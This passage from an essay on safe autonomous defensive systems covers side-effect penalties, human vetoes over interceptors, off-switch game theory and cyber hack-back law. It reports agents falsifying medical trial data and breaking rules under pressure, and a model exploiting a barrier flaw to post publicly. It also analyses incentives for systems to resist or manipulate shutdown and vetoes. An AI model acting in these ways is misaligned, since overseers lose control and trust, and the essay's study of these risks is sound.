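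For example, a guard might end up switched off, at the north gate or at the south gate, with rewards of 3, 1 and 0 assigned to these outcomes in some order. Being switched off gets the 3 in two of the six possible orders, so staying on is optimal in the other four. If there are 100 possible end states and the guard is switched off in only one, staying on is optimal in 99 percent of the orders. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments.

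The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally in a finite world it observes completely. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result on power to nearly optimal policies. The theorem also counts every shuffle equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose goals at random. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

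Thorstad thinks these gaps are serious. Avoiding shutdown falls far short of trying to disempower humanity, and an agent acts on its actual goals, even if most shuffles of them would favour something else. Thorstad also imagines replacing the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The theorem then implies that most shuffles favour going to Dreamland. If that seems absurd, we should also doubt a conclusion about shutdown that depends on modelling it as a single state.

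This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, but the worry about a protective system doesn't depend on the theorem. The depot example uses one specific goal and no shuffling, and a strike across a border falls far short of disempowering humanity. Thorstad also remarks that money would help with many goals, but that robbing a bank is still out of the question because other people's welfare and the law matter too. A system that only minimises expected deaths in its town has no such values, so a designer would have to supply them.

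### Short horizons and penalties for side effects

Shortening the planning horizon can make a first strike less attractive. If the town's system plans only five months ahead, waiting leads to 0.5 expected deaths and striking leads to 0.6, so it waits. Giving later deaths less weight has a similar effect.

But a short horizon also leaves out harm that the strike causes later. Suppose a more precise strike would kill only 0.2 people on average but provoke a reprisal that kills two people in the eighth month. Over ten months, striking leads to 2.2 expected deaths and waiting leads to 1.0, so a system that counts all ten months would wait. A system that counts only the first five months compares 0.2 deaths with 0.5 and strikes.

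Another approach is to penalize the system for changing the world more than its task requires. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability, which adds a penalty for every state of the world that is now harder to reach than it would have been under a baseline. Destroying the depot would be penalized because it would make every future that contains the depot harder or impossible to reach.

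Turner and two co-authors then proposed attainable utility preservation. They give the system a list of other goals and penalise any action that changes how well the system could achieve them, compared with doing nothing:

penalty = average over the other goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|,

where Q is how well the system could do on one of those goals afterwards. Because the formula counts increases as well as decreases, it discourages the system from gaining power as well as from breaking things.

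Both measures need a baseline, and each of the usual choices can cause trouble for a guard.

| Baseline | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | A neighbour's new houses count as damage, so the system gains by stopping the builders |
| The world if the system had never acted | After saving people from a rocket, the system may reduce some kinds of penalty by letting them die after all |
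| The world if the system does nothing from now on | Once it has fired a missile that it could still divert, letting the missile hit costs nothing |

The baseline also determines whether a penalty grows with the length of the horizon. If the system compares each action with doing nothing from now on, the penalty for destroying the depot applies once, and the harm from a long enough wait exceeds it. If the system compares the world with one in which it had never acted, the penalty applies every month the depot is missing, so it grows as fast as the harm from waiting.

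How well this second arrangement works depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the penalty for the missing depot is 0.2 a month. If the militia's rockets cause 0.3 expected deaths a month, the system will still strike first over any horizon longer than six months. Now suppose the original militia, whose rockets cause 0.1 expected deaths a month, has begun firing a salvo that will kill ten people unless the system destroys the depot. Over 100 months, destroying the depot leads to 0.6 expected deaths plus a penalty of 20, for a total of 20.6. Holding fire leads to the ten deaths from the salvo plus another ten expected deaths later, for a total of 20, so the system lets the salvo land. The same penalty fails to prevent a first strike in one case and still blocks plain defence in the other, because relative reachability measures how much has changed and does not account for who was attacking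 whom.

Attainable utility preservation has a different weakness because it measures the system's own abilities. If a shepherd doesn't affect the system's ability to achieve any of the listed goals, the system can kill the shepherd without penalty. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has also described a loophole in which a system builds a helper to pursue its goal while keeping its own abilities at the baseline level.

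### Defence as staying out of other people's boundaries

A penalty that ignores who is attacking cannot define defence, so some researchers have tried to define defence by where an action takes effect. Nozick described rights as boundaries around people. In a 2022 essay series, Andrew Critch proposed treating boundaries as a basic concept for AI safety. A boundary in this sense separates the inside of a person, group or country from the outside, so that influences pass between them only through particular channels, such as a country's ports. A defensive system would keep unwanted things from crossing its own side's boundary and would not force its way across anyone else's.

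This handles the simple cases well, without adding up any deaths. The depot lies inside the militia's boundary, so the system may not strike it, however far ahead it plans. A rocket in flight has left that boundary and is about to cross the town's, so the system may destroy it.

Almost everything crosses a boundary to some extent, so the designer needs to specify which crossings matter. The town's radar beam and the noise of its guns, for example, both enter the neighbouring country. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick allowed some crossings without consent if the person responsible pays compensation. That rule might cover a minute of jamming that also cuts off a neighbour's phones, but it can't cover killing someone, because nobody can compensate the dead.

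A system can also do great harm without crossing a boundary, for example by damming a river on its own side of the border and leaving the next town without water. And it sometimes has to cross a boundary to defend people. If a gunman is shooting in the town square, using force to stop him crosses the boundary of his body. The rule then needs an exception for people who crossed someone else's boundary first, so the system again has to try to recognise an attack.

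Disputed land causes the most trouble for a boundary rule, which is most useful where everyone already agrees on the boundary. If two countries claim the same valley, each can send a machine to defend it, and each machine will treat the other as an intruder. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about Nozick, noting that we can't say what counts as aggression until we have settled what rights people have.

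### Do trained agents keep to a limit that blocks their task?

All these remedies assume a system will follow the rule or penalty its designers intended. This is easy to arrange in a short program but harder in a trained model, where the limit may be only a sentence in its instructions. Recent experiments have tested whether language-model agents obey such a sentence when it prevents them from finishing their work.

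*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 models under pressure to reach a target. In one of the 40 scenarios, an agent has to recruit at least 50 patients for a medical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model changed the blood test results of the 25 others so that they would qualify, calling the real results data entry errors. Across all the scenarios, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20. Newer models had a higher rate than their predecessors in four product families and a lower rate in five.

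A model's ability to explain why an action is wrong is weak evidence that it will refrain. Many of the models in the benchmark carried out actions that they later judged unethical. This bears on another of Thorstad's arguments, in which Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that were impossible to complete within the rules. In one example, an agent was told to shrink a store of records below a size limit, but deleting everything it was allowed to delete was not enough, and the remaining records were under a legal hold. The agent could always stop and report the problem. Across four models, agents broke the rule in 29.2 percent of runs. With added prompts urging the agent to keep going until it finished,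 the rate doubled to 58.3 percent. The one commercial model's rate rose from zero to 27.1 percent.

The same experiment varied how a simulated user behaved. With the added prompts, the three open-weight models broke the rules in 68.8 percent of runs when they worked alone, 65.3 percent when the user told them to carry on because they were trusted, and 41.7 percent when the user kept asking why they had taken their most recent action.

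*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) likewise tested eight models on security-testing tasks that they could complete only by exceeding the stated limits. Agents did so in about 13 to 66 percent of runs, depending on the model. Caldwell and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for tasks that also have a permitted solution.

Agents do better in more ordinary conditions, though not uniformly. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which simulates office work with customer records, agents obeyed every prohibition in 91.2 percent of the 2,640 runs that included any. Coding agents did worse at following rules about how to do the work. In *ANCHOR* (2026), the most compliant agent completed 43.6 percent of its tasks but followed every rule in only 19.0 percent, so it completed at least 24.6 percent of the tasks while breaking some rule.

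None of these agents controlled a weapon, and breaking a coding rule is very different from bombing a depot. The impossible tasks are the most relevant, even though they are artificial, because a defensive system will sometimes face one too. When a town has run out of interceptors and the rockets keep coming, the system can't protect the town without attacking the launchers, which its rules may forbid. Instructions to protect people no matter what would resemble the prompts that doubled the violations. A designer could tell the system explicitly that stopping and reporting is acceptable, but Lee and colleagues' agents already had that option and often didn't take it.

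An agent can also lose track of a limit without any pressure to break it. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their notes with a shorter summary, which can omit a prohibition. In one task described in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), an operator told an agent to plan the reversal of a faulty software release but not to carry it out. Runs with and without the full prohibition began with the same steps and diverged only after the prohibition disappeared from the agent's summary.

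A runtime filter would not lose the rule in this way, which is a good reason to put a ban on first strikes there instead of in a model's instructions. But the filter would have to withstand the system it restrains. Lee and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which OpenAI told a model to post its results only to an internal channel, while the task's documentation specified a public submission. A software barrier blocked the model from reaching the public site, but the model found a flaw in the barrier and made the submission anyway.

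## What can a human supervisor do when there are only seconds to act?

A missile that a ship's radar detects 25 kilometres away will arrive in about 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, and in 25 seconds at 1,000. The ship can't easily get more warning from its own radar, because the curve of the Earth hides a missile flying just above the waves until it is roughly this close. The supervisor gets only part of that time, because the system needs a few seconds to confirm and classify the track, and an interceptor needs time to fly out and meet the missile at a safe distance.

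Suppose tracking takes 10 seconds, the interceptor averages 900 metres a second, and it must hit the missile at least 3 kilometres from the ship. The slower missile reaches that distance after 73 seconds and the interceptor takes about 3 seconds to get there, so the ship must launch within 70 seconds. The last row of the table leaves time for a second interceptor, including 5 seconds to check whether the first one hit.

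| Seconds available | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to impact | 83 | 25 |
| From detection to the last useful launch | 70 | 19 |
| For the supervisor, after tracking | 60 | 9 |
| For the supervisor, if the ship may need a second shot | 49 | None |

A supervisor with 60 seconds can radio an aircraft or ask another ship's crew what they see, but one with nine seconds can press a button and learn hardly anything that the machine hasn't already measured. Eight slow missiles arriving together would also leave less than eight seconds for each. Earlier detection helps more than faster thinking. A radar aircraft that spotted the faster missile at 100 kilometres would give the supervisor 84 seconds instead of nine.

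### What a veto is worth

A veto is useful only if the supervisor cancels mistaken shots more readily than correct ones, or if most of the shots are mistaken anyway. As before, let p be the chance that the target is attacking, M the deaths a correct shot prevents and F the deaths a mistaken one causes. If the supervisor cancels a share c of mistaken shots and a share e of correct ones, the veto saves

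(1 − p)cF − peM

lives per alarm on average. Take the earlier figures of 30 sailors at risk and 31 deaths from an average mistake. In peacetime, when 9 percent of alarms are real, the veto saves lives unless the supervisor cancels correct shots about ten times as readily as mistaken ones. In a war in which 92 percent of alarms are real, the supervisor has to cancel mistaken shots about eleven times as readily as correct ones.

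A human supervisor is useful when they have information the machine lacks, such as a phone call from an airport. In the peacetime case, even a supervisor who cancelled shots at random would save lives, but only because a machine that fires on a 9 percent chance has too low a threshold. Raising that threshold would have the same benefit without a supervisor.

Anugrah's proposed timer would delay each shot and let it go ahead unless someone cancelled it. A fixed delay of 20 seconds would fit easily within the 60 seconds available against the slower missile, but the faster one would hit the ship before the timer ran out. The timer would work better if it counted down to the last moment when a launch would still be useful, although the ship would then give up its second shot.

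The designer also has to decide what the system does if the supervisor doesn't respond. A system that fires after a set time unless the supervisor vetoes it can still defend the ship when the supervisor is injured or busy. Requiring approval before firing is safer around airliners but riskier when the ship is under attack.

A delay can prevent a mistake even if the supervisor does nothing, because the radar keeps collecting data. Such a delay might have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003.

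### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot's computer mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar), and the crew then had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

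Several earlier decisions had made the mistake likely. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado matched them when it began descending towards its base. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The battery queried the jet for its encrypted friendly code and got no reply, probably because the jet's transponder had lost power without the airmen being warned. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, but the battery had not loaded it.

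The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their exercises focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. This crew also had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace, because its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States and the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

The American investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The decision was also not unusually rushed. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes. That is hard to reconcile exactly with the British figure, but on either account the crew had far longer than nine seconds.

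Less than two weeks later, another Patriot killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The system had misclassified his aircraft too, and someone approved the shot, according to the AI Incident Database. In both cases, human oversight did not stop the system's error from leading to a launch.

### Why people accept a computer's mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a computer recommends without looking for evidence against it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simple simulated aircraft, some of them with a computer that monitored the gauges. Students with the computer noticed only 59 percent of the problems it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97 percent of those problems. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, students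 took it about 65 percent of the time.

Professional training doesn't remove the bias. Mosier and colleagues had earlier tested airline pilots in a simulator, and every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut down the healthy engine. In a 2024 experiment, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

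These experiments suggest that a crew needs practice at rejecting the machine's advice, although nobody in them was under fire, and fear could make a real crew more or less likely to follow that advice. If the machine is right in every exercise, the crew learns that checking is a waste of time. Trainers could include enough false alarms to make checking worthwhile, but not so many that the crew stops believing real ones.

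### Recent friendly fire

People make similar mistakes when the machine gives them too little help. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea after its crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. The ship's data link had been down for about three hours that evening, its equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks, and its crew believed all the friendly jets had already landed.

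A supervisor who wants to stop a mistake also has to know about it. After the cruiser shot down the first jet, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the strike group's watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to stop, and those on watch didn't know that the identification equipment was not working. The Navy later found that the software fault behind this also affected other ships.

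In March 2026 a Kuwaiti fighter pilot reportedly shot down three American F-15s by mistake during Iranian drone attacks, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*. All the airmen survived. In December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because another US aircraft had incorrectly targeted the jet, according to a preliminary military assessment quoted by Slayton (2026) in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. A US official quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* said such near misses are common there because pilots have to fly close to the drones they are shooting at.

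These cases show that requiring a human decision is weak protection when the human has the same bad information as the machine. They aren't enough to determine whether machines or people make such mistakes more often, because nobody has published how many correct decisions each made.

### Before activation or during use?

If supervision during an attack is so weak, perhaps most of the control has to come earlier. Kleczkowska divides human control into three phases. During development, people choose the machine's criteria and test it in realistic conditions. During deployment, a trained operator who understands its limits decides whether to switch it on at a given place and time. During operation, the machine applies the decisions people have already made. Kleczkowska emphasizes development and deployment most. An operator should be able to foresee what might happen after activation, even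 without knowing exactly what will.

Kleczkowska doubts that "meaningful human control" during operation would prevent deliberate crimes, malfunctions or unavoidable harm to civilians, which also occur with weapons that people fully control. This seems right about crimes, since a supervisor who wants to commit one won't press stop. But a stop button is meant for malfunctions. If a gun starts firing at airliners, stopping it after it has fired at the first would protect the others.

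Boulanin and colleagues also want supervision while the weapon runs, and argue that a user must be reasonably certain of an attack's effects and able to limit them. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen takes a position between the two, arguing that people can control a close-in gun that picks its own targets because they set the limits within which it works.

The Tornado inquiry supports Kleczkowska's account of where the causes lie. The broad criteria date from development, and the lack of codes and radio equipment dates from deployment. But the inquiry also found that a delay during operation would probably have prevented the deaths despite the earlier failures. Early decisions can make mistakes rare, and a supervisor with enough time and information can stop some of those that remain.

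### What the supervisor needs to see

The UN expert group's discussions use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". For an interceptor, the context includes how many seconds are left, so the interface should show a countdown to the last moment when a launch would still be useful, and what will happen if nobody acts. It should also show what a mistaken shot would hit and let the supervisor cancel the shot with one simple action. If the interceptor can destroy itself in flight, the same action should trigger self-destruction after launch.

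The supervisor also needs to know why the machine has classified a target as hostile and which evidence is missing. Suppose that hostile aircraft never send a friendly code and that friendly ones reply 98 percent of the time when the ship's equipment works. No reply then multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 50. If the ship's equipment is down half the time, the ship gets no reply from friendly aircraft 51 percent of the time, and silence multiplies the odds by only about 2. The Gettysburg's crew could not tell from the silence alone which situation they were in, so a warning that the equipment was faulty would have helped them more than another assessment of the target.

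When several missiles arrive together, the supervisor can't give each one full attention, so the interface has to limit what it presents. The system could handle unguided rockets by itself and refer any target that might have people on board to the supervisor. This depends on the system flagging its doubtful classifications, and the Patriot's criteria did not flag the Tornado as doubtful.

### Will the machine accept being stopped?

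So far the supervisor's stop button has always worked. A Phalanx can't resist being stopped, because nothing in its software represents the button or the crew. A more capable system that can predict what its supervisors will do might resist, because cancelling a shot could leave someone unprotected.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working. In their game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain about U. If the person knows U and always decides rationally, the three choices are worth the following on average:

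- acting at once: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0
- letting the person decide: E[max(U, 0)]

Letting the person decide is never worse than the other options, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. It is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Suppose the system in this game controls an interceptor. A shot is worth 10 if the target is a missile and −20 if it is an airliner, and the system estimates a 70 percent chance that it is a missile. Firing at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Asking a supervisor who can always tell the difference is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the system asks.

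The result weakens if the supervisor can be wrong. If their error rate is e for both kinds of target, asking is worth 7 − 13e, which falls below 1, the value of acting without asking, when e exceeds about 46 percent. A system that is 95 percent sure should stop asking when e exceeds about 9.5 percent. If it is certain that the target is a missile, any chance of a wrong veto is a reason to bypass the supervisor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this and give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

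Time pressure makes supervisors err more. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) mentions people who cannot process data fast enough, as in millisecond stock trading. With nine seconds left, a fast and confident interceptor would have the least reason to accept a veto, although its confidence might come from criteria as broad as the Patriot's. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain.

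Making the system uncertain about everything is a poor solution, because then it can't choose useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse as the number of options grows.

Even a perfectly rational supervisor may not be enough if the machine knows things the supervisor doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code is for. Running old code on the new system does little harm, but running new code on the old system crashes the computer. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff rises to 1.75,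 partly because the user can now infer from being asked that the code is new.

An interceptor with better sensors than its crew could have the same reason to sometimes act without asking. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always leave the decision to the user if it can pass on everything it has observed. But giving the user more information without passing on everything sometimes makes the best assistant defer less. Asking also has no downside in the game, whereas a real threat gets closer every second an interceptor waits.

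A system designed to protect people may still weaken their veto. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. The possibility of an override lowers the agent's expected success, so it has a reason to make overrides less likely, and it can often do this without hurting anyone. For example, a town's defensive system might make every threat look as alarming as possible so that the crew never dares to cancel a shot.

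Clark adds that the people who hold the veto are usually a small part of the population. If five crew members supervise a system that protects 100,000 people, even serious harm to the five hardly changes the sum of everyone's welfare. Clark accepts that, under the conditions of the off-switch game, the argument fails for an agent that is uncertain about its goal, and that people disagree about how common agents with settled goals are.

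*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defines the formal shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its task competently. Engineers can secure the shutdown itself with a switch that cuts power to the launcher and that the planning software can't reach, but the software can still influence when people use the switch.

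### Obedience against restraint

A system that obeys every order is easy to supervise but can easily be misused. In Gould and Hamilton's Vengeance case, the protected community could order such a system to join the attack. A system that refuses such an order is safer in that case, but it takes a decision away from its supervisors, who may have been right to give the order.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a milder form of this conflict. They show that when people's orders don't always serve their own preferences, a robot that works out those preferences can do better than one that follows orders literally. But its performance suffers if it has the wrong model of what people care about or how rational they are. They suggest that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

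It makes sense for a weapon to treat orders to stop differently from orders to use more force. The system may let an attack through if it wrongly obeys an order to stop, but it may start an attack if it wrongly obeys an order to expand its targets.

| Rule for new orders | A rogue commander orders an attack | The crew wants to stop a mistake | The town really needs more force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey every order | It attacks | It stops | One order is enough |
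| Refuse every change | It refuses | It continues | It cannot respond |
| Judge each order itself | Depends on its judgement | Depends on its judgement | Depends on its judgement |
| Obey any order to stop, but require several approvals for wider force | It attacks only if enough people approve | It stops | It waits for the approvals |

The last rule looks best, although its designers have to decide how many approvals to require. Suppose three people hold keys, each has a 5 percent chance of approving an unjustified attack, and each is available in an emergency 90 percent of the time. If these chances are independent, requiring two approvals cuts the risk of wrongful approval to 0.7 percent and leaves a 97 percent chance of reaching enough people. Requiring all three cuts the risk to about 0.01 percent, but the chance of reaching everyone falls to 73 percent.

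It is optimistic to assume that the key holders will judge independently, because three officers in the same command centre may all believe the same false report, as many people on the Gettysburg did. The keys protect better if their holders have separate sources of information and separate superiors. For example, an outside sponsor might hold one key and the protected community another.

An enemy could also steal a code and switch off the town's defences just before an attack, so the system should check who is giving the order. It could let any crew member cancel a single shot, but let only a few people shut it down completely. Restarting the system within its old limits should be quicker than widening those limits, because the crew will hesitate to stop it if restarting is slow.

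Some orders fit neither category. An order to stop protecting the eastern half of a town reduces the system's use of force, but it could expose the people there to a massacre. An order to move an interceptor beside guns that are shelling a neighbour involves no new target. The several-approvals rule should therefore cover changes to whom the system protects and where it operates, as well as what it may shoot.

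### When communications fail

A supervisor can stop the system only while in contact with it. A system that shuts down whenever it loses contact gives an enemy a reason to jam it, but one that carries on as before runs unsupervised, possibly for days. The British inquiry counted the Patriot battery's autonomous operation among the causes of the Tornado's loss, because better contact would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly jet.

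A compromise is to let the system continue with fewer permissions when a connection fails, and never with more. The permissions it loses should depend on which connection has failed. If it has lost contact only with its supervisors, it can still use information about friendly aircraft, but nobody can cancel a shot. If it has lost that information too, it should stop firing at anything that might have people on board. It could still intercept unguided rockets, since its own radar shows where they will land.

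For example, a town's system that loses all contact might keep intercepting rockets in flight but immediately stop engaging aircraft. It could shut down after two hours unless someone on site renewed its permission with a physical key. An enemy could exploit this by jamming the link and then sending a crewed bomber. The town would have to accept that risk or keep a trained crew beside the launcher, with their own switch and enough independent information to use it well.

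When the system regains contact, it may receive orders that are out of date. An order to widen its targets may have been correct when a commander sent it but wrong by the time it arrives, for instance because a ceasefire has begun. Each order to widen targets should carry an expiry time, and the system should discard any that have expired. The system should still obey a delayed order to stop, because the people who sent it can lift it once they are back in contact.

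## Do the same limits work for automatic defence of computer networks?

A program that defends a computer network can often stop an attack by changing only its owner's machines, whereas a missile-defence system has to fire something. For example, if a program at a water company detects a billing-office computer sending customer records to an unknown address, it can block the address, disconnect the computer, or suspend the account whose password the intruder stole. Lawyers call this passive defence. Active defence means acting on someone else's machines, usually through a hack-back, in which the program breaks into the computer that the attack seems to come from and disables it or collects evidence.

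Governments have mostly discussed autonomous weapons and network defence separately. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, report that the drafters of the American directive left out cyber capabilities because they were short of time and the subject was already complicated. Liivoja and Väljataga find the separation odd. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged an Iranian uranium plant, needed no live instructions once inside and was arguably the first highly autonomous weapon.

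### Inside and outside one's own network

Schmitt (2020) argues in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* that passive defence doesn't violate another country's sovereignty, because it takes place at home. A hack-back might, depending on its effect. Physical damage clearly counts as a violation, and on the prevailing view, permanently disabling a machine does too. Governments disagree about milder effects. France counts any effect on its territory from a cyber operation by another state, while Britain said in 2018 that there was no separate rule on sovereignty in cyberspace. If a state's program froze a foreign server for a minute, France would probably consider that unlawful, but Britain probably would not.

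A hack-back counts as force if it does serious enough harm, for example by making machinery destroy itself. A state may use force only in self-defence against an armed attack, and it is unclear when a cyber operation amounts to one. Killing people or destroying property on a large scale would qualify, but states disagree about economic damage. Stroppa noted in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* that no state had yet publicly described a cyber operation as an armed attack. Most automatic replies would therefore have to satisfy the rules for responses short of force.

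A private company that hacks back will usually also break national laws against computer intrusion. In a 2026 survey by Schwarz Digits, a German IT services company, 59 percent of firms wanted private actors to have the power to hack back, and 79 percent supported hack-backs by governments.

### Margulies on speed and proportionality

The main argument for letting software respond on its own is that an attack can do damage in seconds. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, Margulies (2020) worries that overly strict rules would reward whoever attacks first. Before using force, a state normally has to consider whether firewalls or milder cyber operations would be enough. Margulies argues that a state facing an all-out attack on its power grid may not have time for this, and should be able to rely on earlier tests of those options. If the attacker has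 only sent infected emails to a power plant's staff, there is time to scan the network and warn people, so immediate force would be neither necessary nor proportionate.

This argument supports automatic blocking better than automatic hack-backs. The only fast response to a missile may be forceful, but in a network, disconnecting a machine is also fast and can give people time to decide about anything stronger. The exception is a system that cannot be safely disconnected, such as a control computer that keeps a power station running.

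Margulies thinks proportionality should depend on both what would stop further attacks and how large the original attack was. He would also allow the victim a "margin of appreciation", or some room to exceed the original harm. If an attack damages machinery at one defence factory, the victim could hit the control systems of several such factories or briefly cut off the attacking army's electricity, but could not destroy the attacking country's whole power grid. He reasons that nobody can predict effects in connected networks exactly, so a state that must never exceed the original harm would have to aim well below it.

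That is sensible for a single reply. But if both sides have automated their defences and each reply slightly exceeds the last attack, they will escalate just as the destroyer and the patrol aircraft did. A designer could prevent this by measuring every reply against the first attack and limiting the total.

For responses below the threshold of force, Margulies also compares the interests at stake. In a 1978 case, France stopped an American airline from switching to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris. The United States threatened to halt Air France's flights from Paris to Los Angeles, and a tribunal held that this was not clearly disproportionate. Both measures concerned air travel. Margulies thinks disrupting French police or banking networks over the same dispute would arguably have gone too far.

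He makes the margin depend on four safeguards:

- **Reconnaissance.** The state maps a potential attacker's networks in advance, so that its software can find the right target.
- **Coordination.** Several different programs check each other's conclusions.
- **Repairs.** The state helps to fix any damage to bystanders, for instance by sending them a software patch.
- **Review.** Independent experts examine how the software behaved and why.

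Reconnaissance is the most troubling of these. Margulies argues that spying is a duty wherever it is feasible, and imagines a state hiding autonomous software in a rival's government networks, where it could watch for an attack and immediately launch a matching one in response. This would probably make identification more accurate. But a rival that found the software would have good reason to treat it as preparation for a first strike, because it could also launch one.

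The other safeguards are less provocative, though coordination helps only if the programs don't all make the same mistake. Margulies admits that repairs are the least feasible safeguard and the furthest from existing law. A patch that restores a server also can't undo the effects of the outage.

### Could software check the conditions for a countermeasure?

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state uses to make another state stop breaking international law or repair the harm. It must stay below the threshold of force and respect basic human rights. Software could check some of the other conditions more fully than others.

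Another state must already have broken international law. A program can detect that someone copied or erased files, but this doesn't settle whether the act was illegal. Most scholars consider peacetime spying lawful, so only copying files may not break international law, though wiping a thousand computers probably does.

The countermeasure must also be aimed at the responsible state, although it need not hit the machine or agency that carried out the attack. Schmitt thinks the state taking the countermeasure generally bears the risk of blaming the wrong state, even if the mistake is reasonable. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to international law in cyberspace, reports that most of its experts agreed, though some would excuse an honest and reasonable error. On the majority view, a government cannot justify a misdirected countermeasure by showing that its software attributed the attack with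 95 percent confidence.

*Article 51. Proportionality*, in the UN's articles on state responsibility, requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how serious the wrong was and which rights are at stake. (This is not Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defence.) The rule sets an upper limit, which the purely functional approach lacks. Software can count the hours a website was down, but it cannot measure how much an election matters compared with a port. It may not even be able to identify what a foreign server does.

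A countermeasure should be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. This is the easiest condition to build in. A program might flood a server with traffic for ten minutes, stop, and test whether the server works again. But Margulies notes that someone who couldn't sell shares during those ten minutes may have lost money for good.

Finally, the injured state must normally ask the other state to stop before acting, though it may skip some formalities in an emergency. A program could send this request within a second, but the other state could not answer that quickly. Schmitt says a strict duty to give notice would rule out an automatic reply to an incoming attack, so a government using automatic replies would need a convincing argument that the case was urgent.

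Stroppa concludes that current software can't reliably meet these conditions, partly because nobody can encode qualitative judgement in a program. That reason looks weaker now that the best language models can apply open-ended legal terms fairly well. The lack of evidence is a more lasting problem, because even a model that applied the law perfectly couldn't identify the attacker without it. Schmitt is less worried about the law itself and regards the difficulties as mostly factual.

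Stroppa sees more room for automatic retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as blocking another country's traffic at one's own border or luring intruders into a decoy file. Retorsion requires no proof of who attacked and no test of proportionality. Stroppa also suggests that a program could gain access to an attacker's network and leave people to decide what to do with that access. That seems much riskier, since breaking in may itself cause damage.

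### An attack routed through a hospital

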